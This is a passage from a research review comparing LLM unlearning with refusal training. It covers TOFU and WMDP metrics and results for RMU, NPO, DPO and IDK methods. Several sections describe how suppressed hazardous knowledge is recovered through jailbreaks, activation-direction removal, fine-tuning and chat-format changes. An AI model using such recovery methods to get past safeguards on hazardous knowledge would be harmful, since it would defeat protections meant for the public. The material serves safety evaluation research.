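A recovery test can also be too powerful. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), reports researchers' finding that one attack, which directly adjusts the numbers representing the model's input, could make a model output things it had never learned. In that case, the tester has unintentionally supplied the answer. The natural check is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge, so a version of the retrained reference is useful here too.

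Still, irrecoverability and retraining equivalence are separate requirements. Replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers would remove every fact in it, but the model would be nothing like a retrained one. In the case of the two papers, even the retrained model would fail Łucki and colleagues' test, since it would still contain the dangerous finding. For safety, irrecoverability matters more, provided that the model also keeps its other abilities.

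### Damaging the ability itself

Unlearning and refusal may also differ in what happens inside the model. In an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) found that RMU works mostly by flooding the activations with "junk" when the model reads hazardous text. In the comments, a co-author of the WMDP paper wondered whether RMU was still unlearning or a kind of "robust refusal". Arditi replied that he thought of refusal as "an implicit classifier, sitting in front of the model". The model refuses if the classifier labels a request harmful. A jailbreak makes the classifier mislabel the request, and the model's underlying ability is still intact. In his view, unlearning damages the ability itself, so getting past the classifier doesn't restore it. He added that this was his own way of thinking and that he didn't know how it related to the consensus.

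There is good evidence for the claim about refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found a single direction in each model's activations that controlled whether the model refused.

The unlearning half is more doubtful, because RMU seems to create a keyword-sensitive switch, which is itself a kind of classifier. When Arditi and Chughtai removed the junk direction, the model recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They concluded that removing the direction undoes a shallow part of RMU but leaves a deeper part intact. But Łucki and colleagues later restored the RMU model's full biology score with a more thorough version of the same intervention, so at least in biology, the deeper part may only have reflected the limits of the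 earlier test.

A model unlearned with gradient ascent may also contain a detector for the forgotten material. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a model's internal activations on TOFU-style questions about three groups: forgotten authors, retained authors and authors the model had never seen. If the model had really forgotten the first group, its activations for them should resemble those for the unseen authors. After unlearning, the activations for retained and unseen authors were still close together, but those for forgotten authors had moved far from both. Adding a question about a forgotten author to an ordinary question also made the model worse at the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues infer that the model treats forgotten material as a signal to act ignorant. This seems right, although recognising a topic doesn't prove that the model still has every fact about it.

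Unlearning doesn't necessarily work by the same mechanism as refusal, however. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal direction in models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material by six methods, and found a clean one only for a variant of RMU. It found no clean direction even for IDK+AP, which explicitly trains the model to say it doesn't know, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a model isn't withholding answers.

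An unlearning method can work by a clearly different mechanism from refusal and still only suppress knowledge. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examined models in which a final classifier turns internal features into an answer. Many unlearning methods worked mainly by misaligning the features with the classifier, and the features still distinguished the supposedly forgotten material.

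### Good intentions and wrong answers

Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intend, and their labels differ from those of Yoon and colleagues.

| Method | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Intended to remove | Suppression |
| NPO | Intended to remove | Suppression |
| RMU | Intended to suppress | Obfuscation |
| IDK training | Intended to suppress | Refusal |

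Knowing what a method is intended to do helps a reader understand a paper's claims, but it doesn't show what happened to the knowledge. Ren and colleagues themselves argue that gradient ascent, though intended to remove knowledge, in practice suppresses it.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, put NPO in yet another category, obfuscation, which covers methods that hide a fact by adding wrong or irrelevant ones. Suppose a model knows that the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and a developer trains it to say Berlin. The model has learned a false birthplace but may still have the true one, which a well-chosen question could bring out.

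Their test uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. After true unlearning, the entropy should match that of a model trained without the fact. On a question with four options, a model with no information about the answer has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that splits its probability equally between Rantzau and Berlin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, which suggests that the developer hid the birthplace without removing it.

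Sun and colleagues also expect a well-behaved model to say when it lacks information, so they treat refusal as a sign of true unlearning. Yoon and colleagues treat refusal as a different aim from unlearning. TOFU's retrained reference model is evidence against Sun and colleagues' view, because it has no information about Basil's parents and confidently invents some. A better-trained model might say it doesn't know, but so would a model that knew the answer and had learned to withhold it.

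Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model to give every multiple-choice option equal probability. The trained model refused about 93% of open questions, and its entropy on the multiple-choice test was close to that of random guessing. But the training directly rewards even probabilities, so high entropy on that test doesn't prove that the fact is gone. The refusals aren't independent evidence either, since they adjusted the training until the model refused.

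### Kind or degree?

For a single fact, removal seems different in kind from suppression. A suppressed fact can be restored just by changing how the model uses what it has, but restoring a removed fact requires information about that fact. Refusal training aims only to suppress. An unlearning method that removed the fact would therefore do something refusal training isn't designed to do, even if the two resulting models gave identical answers in conversation.

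In practice, the difference will usually be one of degree. The weights may retain a small fraction of a bit of information about the founding year, enough to improve a guess but not to answer reliably. WMDP also covers thousands of facts, and a method might remove some and suppress the rest. A refusal baseline might remove a few by accident, especially if it uses DPO, which lowers the probability of the true answers. It is therefore more useful to measure how much more knowledge an unlearning method removes than a refusal baseline does.

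*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) ranks three levels of unlearning: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting. The survey argues that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting and that none of the methods it reviews achieves it. But it defines true forgetting as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and hazardous knowledge has no such set. This standard is also stricter than some deployments need.

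### When the label doesn't matter

A developer might reasonably call a model safe if it behaves safely, whatever its weights contain. Ren and colleagues accept that suppression can be enough, or even preferable, if the model doesn't output the hazardous knowledge under the conditions in which people will use it. Yoon and colleagues agree for cases where the goal is only to control outputs. Whether suppression is enough depends on what users can do to the model.

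If users can only chat with a model, suppressing hazardous knowledge can be enough, as long as the suppression withstands hostile prompts. The developer can also put filters around the model. Łucki and colleagues don't count one such method as unlearning, because it interferes with hazardous prompts before they reach the model and leaves the weights unchanged. That matters for the definition, but these users have no access to the weights. Removal would still have the advantage that no prompt could extract a missing fact. It wouldn't make every conversation safe, since a user can paste the missing material into the chat and ask for help with it, as Bogen and colleagues point out.

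Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples without receiving its weights. This training can undo suppression, sometimes by accident, but the company can apply unlearning afterwards. The WMDP co-author who commented on Arditi and Chughtai's note explained that the paper mostly assumed this arrangement. The company could also apply refusal training at that point. Either way, the customer is again chatting with a protected model, so the argument holds, though the company has to repeat the work for every customised model. The argument fails if the company applies the protection only before the customer's training.

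It also fails when anyone can download the weights, because the developer then can't stop users from retraining the model or altering its activations. Łucki and colleagues assumed this level of access in their tests. This makes the tests a fair measure of whether RMU removes knowledge, but a harsh measure of RMU as a safeguard, since its developers designed it for models with private weights. Even after knowledge has been removed, a user can teach it to the model again by finding the relevant papers and training on them. Users don't need the papers if the knowledge was only suppressed, because it is still in the weights they downloaded.

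## How does "I don't know" training score on TOFU?

Researchers can use TOFU to compare an IDK-trained model directly with the retrained reference. The IDK-trained model can score almost perfectly on one of TOFU's forgetting measures because it refuses to answer, and fail another because it still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to false ones.

### TOFU's measures

Three of the measures apply to single questions. The simplest is answer probability, which is how likely the model is to produce the correct answer. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Maini and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where q is the question, a is the answer and |a| is its number of tokens. For questions about real writers and world facts, they instead divide the correct answer's probability by the total probability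 of all the answer options.

ROUGE-L recall scores an open answer by the share of the correct answer's words that appear in it in the same order. For example, the training answer about one of TOFU's invented authors is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that writes the same sentence but names romance matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8. "I'm drawing a blank on that one", one of the 100 replies in the original IDK training, scores 0. Llama-2-7B averaged 0.36 before it had seen any of TOFU, so an average near zero suggests refusal or gibberish and not just ignorance.

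The truth ratio compares false answers with a true one. Fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually likely, so Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase it ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and write five false versions, such as one that ends in "Romance". The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(a^{\text{false}}_i\mid q)^{1/|a^{\text{false}}_i|}}{P(a^{\text{true}}\mid q)^{1/|a^{\text{true}}|}}$$

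where $a^{\text{true}}$ is the paraphrase. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth. A model that doesn't know the genre should be somewhere near 1, though this varies because some false answers are more plausible than others.

Forget quality, TOFU's main forgetting score, combines the truth ratios for the whole forget set. Let $F_U(r)$ be the share of forget questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most r, and let $F_R(r)$ be the same share for the retrained reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two:

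$$D = \max_r \left|F_U(r) - F_R(r)\right|$$

It converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass.

Model utility measures how much the model has kept. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores: answer probability, ROUGE and a version of the truth ratio R (1 − R, or 0 if R is above 1), each measured on the retained authors, real writers and world facts. One low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48.

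### Why a refusing model can fail the truth ratio

Suppose a model, before IDK training, gives the paraphrased true answer about Carmen a probability of 0.8 per token and the false answers 0.2 on average, so its truth ratio is 0.25. IDK training teaches it to begin with "I'm" instead of "Carmen", which makes "Carmen" a thousand times less likely as the first token. If its other predictions don't change, every answer that starts with "Carmen", true or false, becomes a thousand times less likely.

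If all these answers are ten tokens long, the probability per token falls by a factor of $1000^{1/10}$, or about 2. It drops from 0.8 to 0.4 for the true answer and from 0.2 to 0.1 for the false answers, so the ratio is still 0.25. The model now refuses every question about Carmen, but its truth ratios haven't changed, so it fails the forget-quality test.

This example assumes that the true and false answers have the same opening and length. TOFU's false answers follow the true answer's template, so the assumption is often roughly right. But if the false answers had 20 tokens and the true answer had 10, the false answers' per-token probability would fall by only about 30%, and the ratio would rise to 0.35 even though the model had forgotten nothing.

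The example also covers only plain IDK training. DPO's penalty on the true answer can raise the ratio.

### The first results

Maini and colleagues tested plain IDK training, gradient ascent and two versions of gradient ascent with a retain loss on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. None of the four methods passed, even when the forget set contained only two authors (1%). Forget quality never exceeded 0.01 on Llama-2-7B and stayed below 0.001 on Phi-1.5. Training Phi-1.5 for ten passes through the forget set instead of five didn't help.

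On Llama-2-7B, IDK training at first sharply reduced utility while improving forget quality. Utility then gradually recovered while forget quality got worse again. Maini and colleagues attribute this zigzag to an unstable balance between the forget and retain losses. The early improvement in forget quality may also have come from general disruption to the model, which later training on the retained authors repaired.

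Zhang and colleagues got better results in 2024 with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They trained the model for ten epochs with each method and reported the best forget quality reached during training. Some of the older methods now passed when the forget set was 1% of the authors. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed, and at 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. That method also passed at 20% and 30%, and at 90% with a heavier weight on the retain loss.

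The IDK and DPO models failed on the 5% and 10% forget sets, and both also answered "I don't know" to questions about common facts. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may be tolerable if the developer only wants to prevent unwanted answers. But it fails TOFU's standard, because the retrained reference model still answers these questions.

### DPO passes after tuning

In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) searched for good settings for every method. With these settings, DPO with "I don't know" replies and a retain loss passed TOFU's test at all three sizes of forget set. Earlier results had suggested that NPO could pass the test but refusal training couldn't.

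| | Forget quality at 1% | At 5% | At 10% | Model utility at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.0002 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

DPO's earlier failure was therefore due at least as much to its settings as to the method. But its text still differed greatly from the retrained reference's. Mekala and colleagues ran an automatic gibberish detector on both models' answers and applied the same statistical test to its scores. For DPO, the p-value was about 0.000007 on the 1% forget set and too small to register on the 10% set. NPO passed the gibberish test at 1% but failed at 5% and 10%. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers about forgotten authors at 10%, and rated 20% of NPO's as sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 65% of DPO's and all of the retrained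 reference's.

Mekala and colleagues also tested which part of a DPO-style loss matters. They trained the model to give invented alternative answers instead of refusals. When training only made these alternatives more likely, forget quality at 10% stayed below 10⁻¹¹. When it also made the true answer less likely, forget quality rose to 0.14 with an ordinary loss and 0.74 with a DPO-style one. This is good evidence that the penalty on the true answer accounts for most of the improvement, which would explain why DPO can pass where plain IDK training fails. The evidence about IDK training is indirect, though, because the replacement answers were false statements about TOFU's fictional authors, not refusals.

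### What a high forget quality proves

A high forget quality shows only that the test found no clear difference between two sets of truth ratios. These ratios are computed on sentences that GPT-4 wrote in advance, so the score doesn't measure what the model itself writes. A model that refuses to answer can therefore score as well as one that invents fluent answers.

The test also detects smaller gaps when the forget set is larger, because it compares more truth ratios per model (40 at 1%, 200 at 5% and 400 at 10%). A gap of D = 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200 and 0.0000002 with 400. A method can therefore pass at 1% and fail at 10% even if it is equally far from the retrained reference in both cases, so a pass at 10% is much better evidence than a pass at 1%.

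The exact value of forget quality means little once it is above 0.05. Mekala and colleagues tried one, two, five and ten invented answers per question in their own method, and forget quality at 10% was 0.06, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.25 respectively. NPO's 0.68 in the table, compared with DPO's 0.37, is therefore weak evidence that NPO forgets better. The comparison is weaker still because Zhang and colleagues reported each method at its best point in training, and Mekala and colleagues chose settings partly by forget quality. Both choices require a retrained reference model, which a developer trying to remove real hazardous knowledge wouldn't have.

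A low score doesn't prove that the model still contains the facts, either. Maini and colleagues compared the retrained reference with the original Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any TOFU author. The original model passed when 1% of the authors were to be forgotten (p = 0.165), but failed at 5% (p = 0.030) and 10% (p = 0.003). It probably failed because, unlike the reference, it had not been trained on the other authors and so had not picked up the usual style of TOFU's answers. Models that share that training and lack the forgotten facts do pass. When Maini and colleagues compared models retrained without 1, 5 and 10% of the authors, the p-values on forgotten facts were between 0.77 and 0.99.

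Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that writes gibberish could pass their test, because it may give true and false answers similarly low probabilities. Such a model doesn't always pass, since one with random weights failed at every size. They recommend reading forget quality together with model utility, which is very low for a broken model. That rules out models that have lost their general abilities, but not a DPO model that refuses only the questions about the forgotten authors.

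### Answers that disappear from the output

More recent results compare what a model writes with how likely it still finds the true answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, tested DPO with refusals, NPO and RMU on six Llama and Qwen models, with a retain loss for every method. Their main subject is a new method that combines unlearning with refusal, but the older methods in their comparison are more useful here. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 10% of the authors in the forget set:

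| | Answer probability per token | ROUGE-L | Extraction strength | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.863 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.385 | 0.007 | 0.382 | 0.576 |
| NPO | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.601 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.159 | 0.000 | 0.558 |

Extraction strength measures the fraction of the correct answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. A score of 0.38 means the model needs, on average, about the first 62% of an answer to complete the rest exactly.

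DPO appears to forget the most of the three methods when measured by ROUGE, because a refusal shares almost no words with the correct answer, but it forgets the least by the other two measures. When asked how Elvin Mammadov's parents influenced his writing, the DPO model replied that it wasn't sure it could answer. The NPO model said his parents were a marine biologist and an artist, when they were actually a paramedic and a lawyer, and the RMU model repeated the word "could".

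At 0.385 per token, the DPO model gives a whole 20-token answer a probability of only about 5 in a billion, which is why the answer never appears. At NPO's 0.015 per token, the probability would be about 1 in 10³⁶. DPO must have weakened later parts of the answers as well as the first word, as expected from its penalty on the true answer. If it had blocked only the first word, the model could have completed nearly every answer once given that word, and extraction strength would be close to 1.

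DPO changed Qwen2.5-3B much less than NPO did, but the written answers barely show it. They overlapped with the truth to a similar extent, with ROUGE scores of 0.29 after DPO and 0.26 after NPO. However, the true answer kept a probability of 0.87 per token after DPO and only 0.08 after NPO. Extraction strength was 0.76 after DPO and 0.07 after NPO. Across the six models at 10%, the probability per token was between about 0.4 and 0.9 after DPO and at most 0.16 after NPO.

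Yang and colleagues describe this measure as the probability of a paraphrased answer. However, the models scored about 0.99 on it before unlearning, so it seems more likely to use the exact wording they were trained on. If so, the scores are weaker evidence of whether the model still prefers the truth when it is reworded. The truth-ratio results don't settle this, because Yang and colleagues use a different formula from TOFU's and report no comparison with a retrained reference.

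The DPO model also seems to have suppressed facts it was supposed to keep. With 5% of the authors in the forget set, the utility of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.60 to 0.22, but extraction strength on the retained authors was still 0.79. The most likely explanation is that the model refused ordinary questions whose answers it could still complete. The drop in utility varied between runs, and with 10% of the authors in the forget set, utility was almost unchanged.

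Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge answer quality. On Llama-3.1-8B at 10%, DPO scored 7.3 out of 10 and NPO scored 1.0. Much of this gap is due to how badly NPO's text had deteriorated, but the scoring also favours refusals. An answer that doesn't refuse can get at most 3 out of 10 for relevance, so even the retrained reference would lose marks because it invents an answer.

### Reasoning models

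Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and a suppressed fact can appear in those steps. AnswerIDK, one form of IDK training for these models, replaces only the final answer in each training example with "I don't know" and leaves the reasoning unchanged. A model trained this way could write in its reasoning that Basil's father was a florist and then answer "I don't know". Its final answer would get a ROUGE score of 0, even though anyone who could see the reasoning could read the fact there.

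Researchers therefore need to score the reasoning as well as the answer. Training the model to refuse immediately, without reasoning, would keep the florist answer out of its normal output. But that answer could still appear if the model did reason, because this training doesn't penalise it either.

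## How does refusal training score on WMDP?

On WMDP, a model can't lower its score just by declining to answer, because the evaluator counts whichever option letter it makes most probable:

$$\text{answer} = \underset{k\,\in\,\{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\ \pi_\theta(k\mid x)$$

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the correct option, B, a probability of 70%, and gives A, C and D 5%, 15% and 10%. Refusal training then makes it start with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and the four letters share the remaining 0.1% in the same proportions as before. B's probability falls to 0.07%, but this is still higher than any other letter's, so the question counts as correct. A model that declined all 1,273 biology questions in conversation could keep the score it had before refusal training.

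A model can also get the question wrong after losing little knowledge. In this example, B's log-probability only has to drop by about 1.5 relative to C's for C to overtake it, and the model could still know the answer after that drop. Forced-choice accuracy therefore ignores refusals, as intended, but can also miss knowledge the model still has.

Li and colleagues gave the model no worked examples and used a standard testing program, because small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answers. Łucki and colleagues adopted the same scoring rule specifically to detect knowledge in models that refuse.

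### The first results

In an early version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues reported that CUT, the predecessor of RMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The starting scores differ slightly from those given earlier because this version had more questions.

The three rival methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, which trains a model to depart from its original predictions on the forget set, lowered the biology score to 45.2% and MMLU by about five points. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, lowered biology to 55.2% and MMLU by 17 points. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered biology by only six points and reduced the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, from 7.33 to the minimum of 1.00. Li and colleagues then applied CUT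 to the larger Yi-34B, where biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. They didn't run the rivals on Yi-34B because of their poor results on Zephyr-7B.

These results show that CUT was far better than three weak alternatives, but they don't show how much of the drop needed unlearning. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested two controls that don't train Zephyr-7B. The first was a one-sentence instruction before every question, telling the model to answer incorrectly if the query could help somebody create a weapon. The second used another small model, Llama-2-7B, to filter the questions. If the filter judged a biology or computing question unsuitable for a general college exam, Zephyr-7B received an instruction to give a random wrong answer. (Filtering the output wouldn't work, because a single letter gives no sign of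 whether an answer is harmful.) The instruction lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 48.7%, and the filter lowered it to 47.5%, compared with 50.2% for SSD and 31.2% for RMU. The filter lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but the instruction lowered it by 12. Neither control changes the weights, so a model can lose 16 of the 39 points between its original score and guessing without losing any knowledge. RMU's drop is twice as large, so these controls don't account for all of it. They are also weak controls, since the paper assumes that users ask direct questions and don't try to get around the safeguard.

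### Twelve methods on one model

Few studies had tested refusal training on WMDP before Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared unlearning methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, the conference version of their 2025 study. Their overview table lists the benchmarks on which earlier work had tested each method. DPO and IDK+AP appear only under TOFU, and the only rejection-based method under WMDP is ELM (erasing via language modelling), which trains a model to answer as it would if a prompt had told it to be a novice in bioweapons. The table omits the DPO baseline that Łucki and colleagues had already run on WMDP.

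Fan and colleagues chose WMDP partly because side effects are hard to judge on TOFU. Fine-tuning a model on TOFU's invented authors already makes it noticeably worse at following instructions.

Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, with each of the twelve methods for 125 steps with a batch size of four. The forget set was WMDP's biology text and the retain set was Wikitext. For the rejection-based methods, they used GPT-4o to turn the forget texts into questions and answers. They tuned the learning rate and retain weight for every method, and also β for NPO, DPO and IDK+AP.

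They then measured forced-choice accuracy and an open-answer score. The open-answer score is the share of questions on which the model writes an answer that, according to a separate language-inference model, implies the correct one. Fan and colleagues put two worked examples before each question to show what a short answer looks like, so that a badly formatted answer wouldn't be counted as forgetting. They repeated the scoring with a larger inference model, which gave nearly the same results, and with GPT-4o mini.

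Several of the twelve methods are variants of ones described earlier. SimNPO removes the comparison with the original model from NPO's loss. RR (representation rerouting) turns activations away from their original direction, while RMU pushes them towards a random one. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, RMU+LAT and TAR add training meant to make the unlearning harder to reverse.

| Method | Family | Open-answer score | Score with GPT-4o mini as judge |
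|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | Divergence-driven | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NPO | Divergence-driven | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | Divergence-driven | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+SAM | Divergence-driven | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+IRM | Divergence-driven | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | Representation-based | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| RR | Representation-based | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| RMU+LAT | Representation-based | 0.21 | 0.17 |
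| TAR | Representation-based | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ELM | Rejection-based | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| DPO with refusals | Rejection-based | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | Rejection-based | 0.07 | 0.08 |

In forced choice, NPO scored 28% and RMU 27%, both close to guessing. The rejection-based methods did worse at unlearning than the other two families on this test, and Fan and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons few researchers use them for unlearning. They did much better in open answers, where DPO removed about two thirds of the original score and IDK+AP removed nine tenths, more than RMU did. Fan and colleagues call DPO the best of the rejection-based methods in open answers, but by their own scores IDK+AP clearly did better, whichever judge they used.

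This reversal is expected of models that have learned to refuse. A refusal can't imply the correct answer, so it counts as forgetting in the open test, but it doesn't affect the forced-choice score. The better open-answer scores are therefore good evidence that DPO and IDK+AP stop the model from giving the answer, but almost no evidence that they remove the knowledge.

DPO's 0.24 is harder to interpret. The two worked examples may have led the model to answer questions it would otherwise have refused. Guessing may also account for some of the score. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the original model's open answer begins with the letter of the correct option, which suggests the open questions still listed all four options. If so, a model that copied out an option at random would score about 0.25. DPO's score could then come from a model that guesses every time, or from one that refuses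 most questions and answers the rest correctly. The same doubt applies to RMU's 0.16.

### Low scores from broken text

The divergence-driven methods score near zero because their models produce incoherent text. On one WMDP question, the original model chose the correct option, B, while the NPO and RMU models both chose D. In forced choice, both appear to have forgotten the answer equally well. When the models wrote their answers out, NPO repeated the string "@nate", and RMU wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

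Fan and colleagues looked at the scores behind these choices, which a model converts into token probabilities. NPO had pushed the scores for all four letters to similarly low values, far below those for the tokens of its nonsense string, so it chose D by only a small margin. RMU's scores looked more like the original model's, but the order of the four letters had changed. Neither pattern looks like that of a model that can understand the question but lacks the knowledge to answer it.

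A broken model scores zero on open-ended questions about any subject, so the open-ended test needs a separate check that the model can still write. Fan and colleagues used two tests that require written answers: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They also used three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU.

DPO did well on the written tests, scoring close to the original model. NPO and related methods did substantially worse on these tests than the representation-based methods. Fan and colleagues describe the two families as comparable on multiple-choice tests, but this overrates NPO, which scored 46% on MMLU compared with 60% for RMU.

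A check on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, shows the problem more starkly, though it covered only NPO and RMU:

| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, forced choice | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP, open answers | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The two models look similar in the first three rows, but the NPO model no longer solves any of the arithmetic problems. NPO's open-answer score is also far higher here than on Llama-3, so its near-zero result in the larger comparison may not hold for other models.

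DPO's good results on IFEval and GSM8K are also limited evidence, because these tests contain formatting and arithmetic tasks that look nothing like the forget set. A model could refuse every ordinary question about microbiology and still pass both. MMLU includes biology, and there DPO was not clearly better than the divergence-driven methods. Evaluators score MMLU the same way as WMDP, by how the model ranks the answer options, so refusals can't explain a lower score. If DPO lowers the MMLU score, the training must have changed how the model ranks the options on ordinary exam questions.

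### Which method came out ahead

Fan and colleagues ranked the twelve methods on four measures (forgetting and general ability, each in multiple-choice and written form) and averaged the ranks. RMU had the best balance overall. DPO was the best of the rejection-based methods, and SimNPO was the best of the divergence-driven ones.

IDK+AP came last because it damaged general ability. This is surprising, as Yuan and colleagues designed its answer-preservation loss to stop a model from refusing too much. Fan and colleagues attribute the damage to the forget term, which directly maximises the probability of a fixed refusal, whereas DPO only makes the refusal more likely relative to the true answer. They tested this by training a model briefly with DPO and then switching to IDK+AP. This model kept more of its general ability and still scored well on forgetting, which supports their explanation.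 The retain set may also matter. TOFU's retain questions closely resemble its forget questions, so answer preservation trains the model on the cases it might wrongly refuse, but Wikitext contains few such cases.

Fan and colleagues also varied the settings of RMU, SimNPO and DPO to see how much general ability each loses as it forgets more. When general ability stayed reasonably high, RMU forgot the most. SimNPO's forgetting score could fall almost to zero, but with a larger loss of general ability. However, their combined forgetting score favours methods that break the model's writing. It is the harmonic mean of forced-choice accuracy and the open-answer score, so the lower number dominates. That suits general ability, where a low number is bad and should count heavily, but a low number is good for forgetting, so one excellent result can hide a poor one. A model with 60% forced-choice accuracy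 and an open-answer score of 0.02 would get a combined score of 0.04, which looks like almost complete forgetting.

### Why one DPO baseline fell to the level of guessing

The DPO model that Łucki and colleagues trained doesn't fit the finding that refusal training does badly in forced choice. These are their results on Zephyr-7B:

| | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 58.1 |
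| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO with refusals | 27.9 | 49.7 |

A two-point difference on 1,273 questions could easily be due to chance, so the three methods are effectively tied in biology. DPO lost the most on MMLU. Someone who saw only the forced-choice accuracy would conclude that the refusal baseline removed as much knowledge as the two unlearning methods.

The training data probably explain a large part of this, although Łucki and colleagues don't test it. Their training questions were in WMDP's format and the rejected reply began with the correct letter, so DPO lowered the probability that the test measures. NPO used the same rejected replies. RMU reached a similar score by training on documents, with no multiple-choice questions.

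The WMDP questions weren't in the training data, so the model must have learned something that carries over to new questions. It may have lost its knowledge of biology, or it may have learned to scramble its choice whenever a technical question has four options.

The chemistry scores support the scrambling explanation. After DPO training on biology questions, the model scored 28.6% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with 45.8% for the original Zephyr-7B. Some chemistry overlaps with biology, but hardly enough to explain a fall almost to the level of guessing (25%). The chemistry score was 37.0% after NPO training on the same questions and 45.8% after RMU. The eight-point loss on MMLU also fits this explanation. The DPO-trained model doesn't seem to have learned to avoid the correct letter systematically, because it would then have scored well below 25%.

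The format of the training data can explain why the score of Łucki and colleagues' DPO baseline fell so far, but maybe not why the scores of the rejection-based models in the later study didn't. Fan and colleagues write that they followed Łucki and colleagues in turning the forget texts into questions. If they also copied the lettered options, something else must explain the difference.

One possible explanation for the difference is the amount of training. Łucki and colleagues generated about 10,000 forget questions and trained for two passes, so their model may have seen up to 20,000 examples. The later study used only 500, in 125 steps of four. But Łucki and colleagues used a learning rate 10 to 50 times smaller, so each step changed the weights less, and the difference between the two runs may be smaller than the difference in the number of examples. They also used a different model.

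The chat format is another possible explanation. Chat models expect special markers around the user's message, which an evaluator can include or leave out. Łucki and colleagues found that this choice had a large effect on DPO's scores. One trial version, trained only on questions with the markers, scored 28.7% in biology when the test used them and 46.8% when it didn't. Another, trained only on questions without them, scored 45.9% without markers and 61.7% with them, almost as high as the original model. They therefore used the markers in half of the training examples for their final model, which scored 27.9% without them and 30.0% with them. If a refusal-trained model learned in one format and was tested in the other, that mismatch alone could make the refusal training look weak in forced choice.

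These trial versions also give the clearest evidence that a model can score low on WMDP and still have the hazardous knowledge. The first version scored 18 points higher without the markers, and its weights were identical in both tests, so the extra points must have come from knowledge it still had.

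## Does hidden knowledge come back more easily after refusal training than after unlearning?

Evidence is mixed on whether knowledge comes back more easily after refusal training than after unlearning. If refusal training hides knowledge and unlearning removes it, recovery tests should bring back much more after refusal training. In the most direct comparison, on Zephyr-7B, knowledge came back more easily after unlearning with RMU than after refusal training, but less easily after unlearning with NPO. The order of the methods is less consistent in tests on Llama-3-8B.

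### Early evidence that the knowledge was gone

Li and colleagues tested whether their models still held the unlearned knowledge, using CUT, RMU's forerunner, in the early version of their paper.

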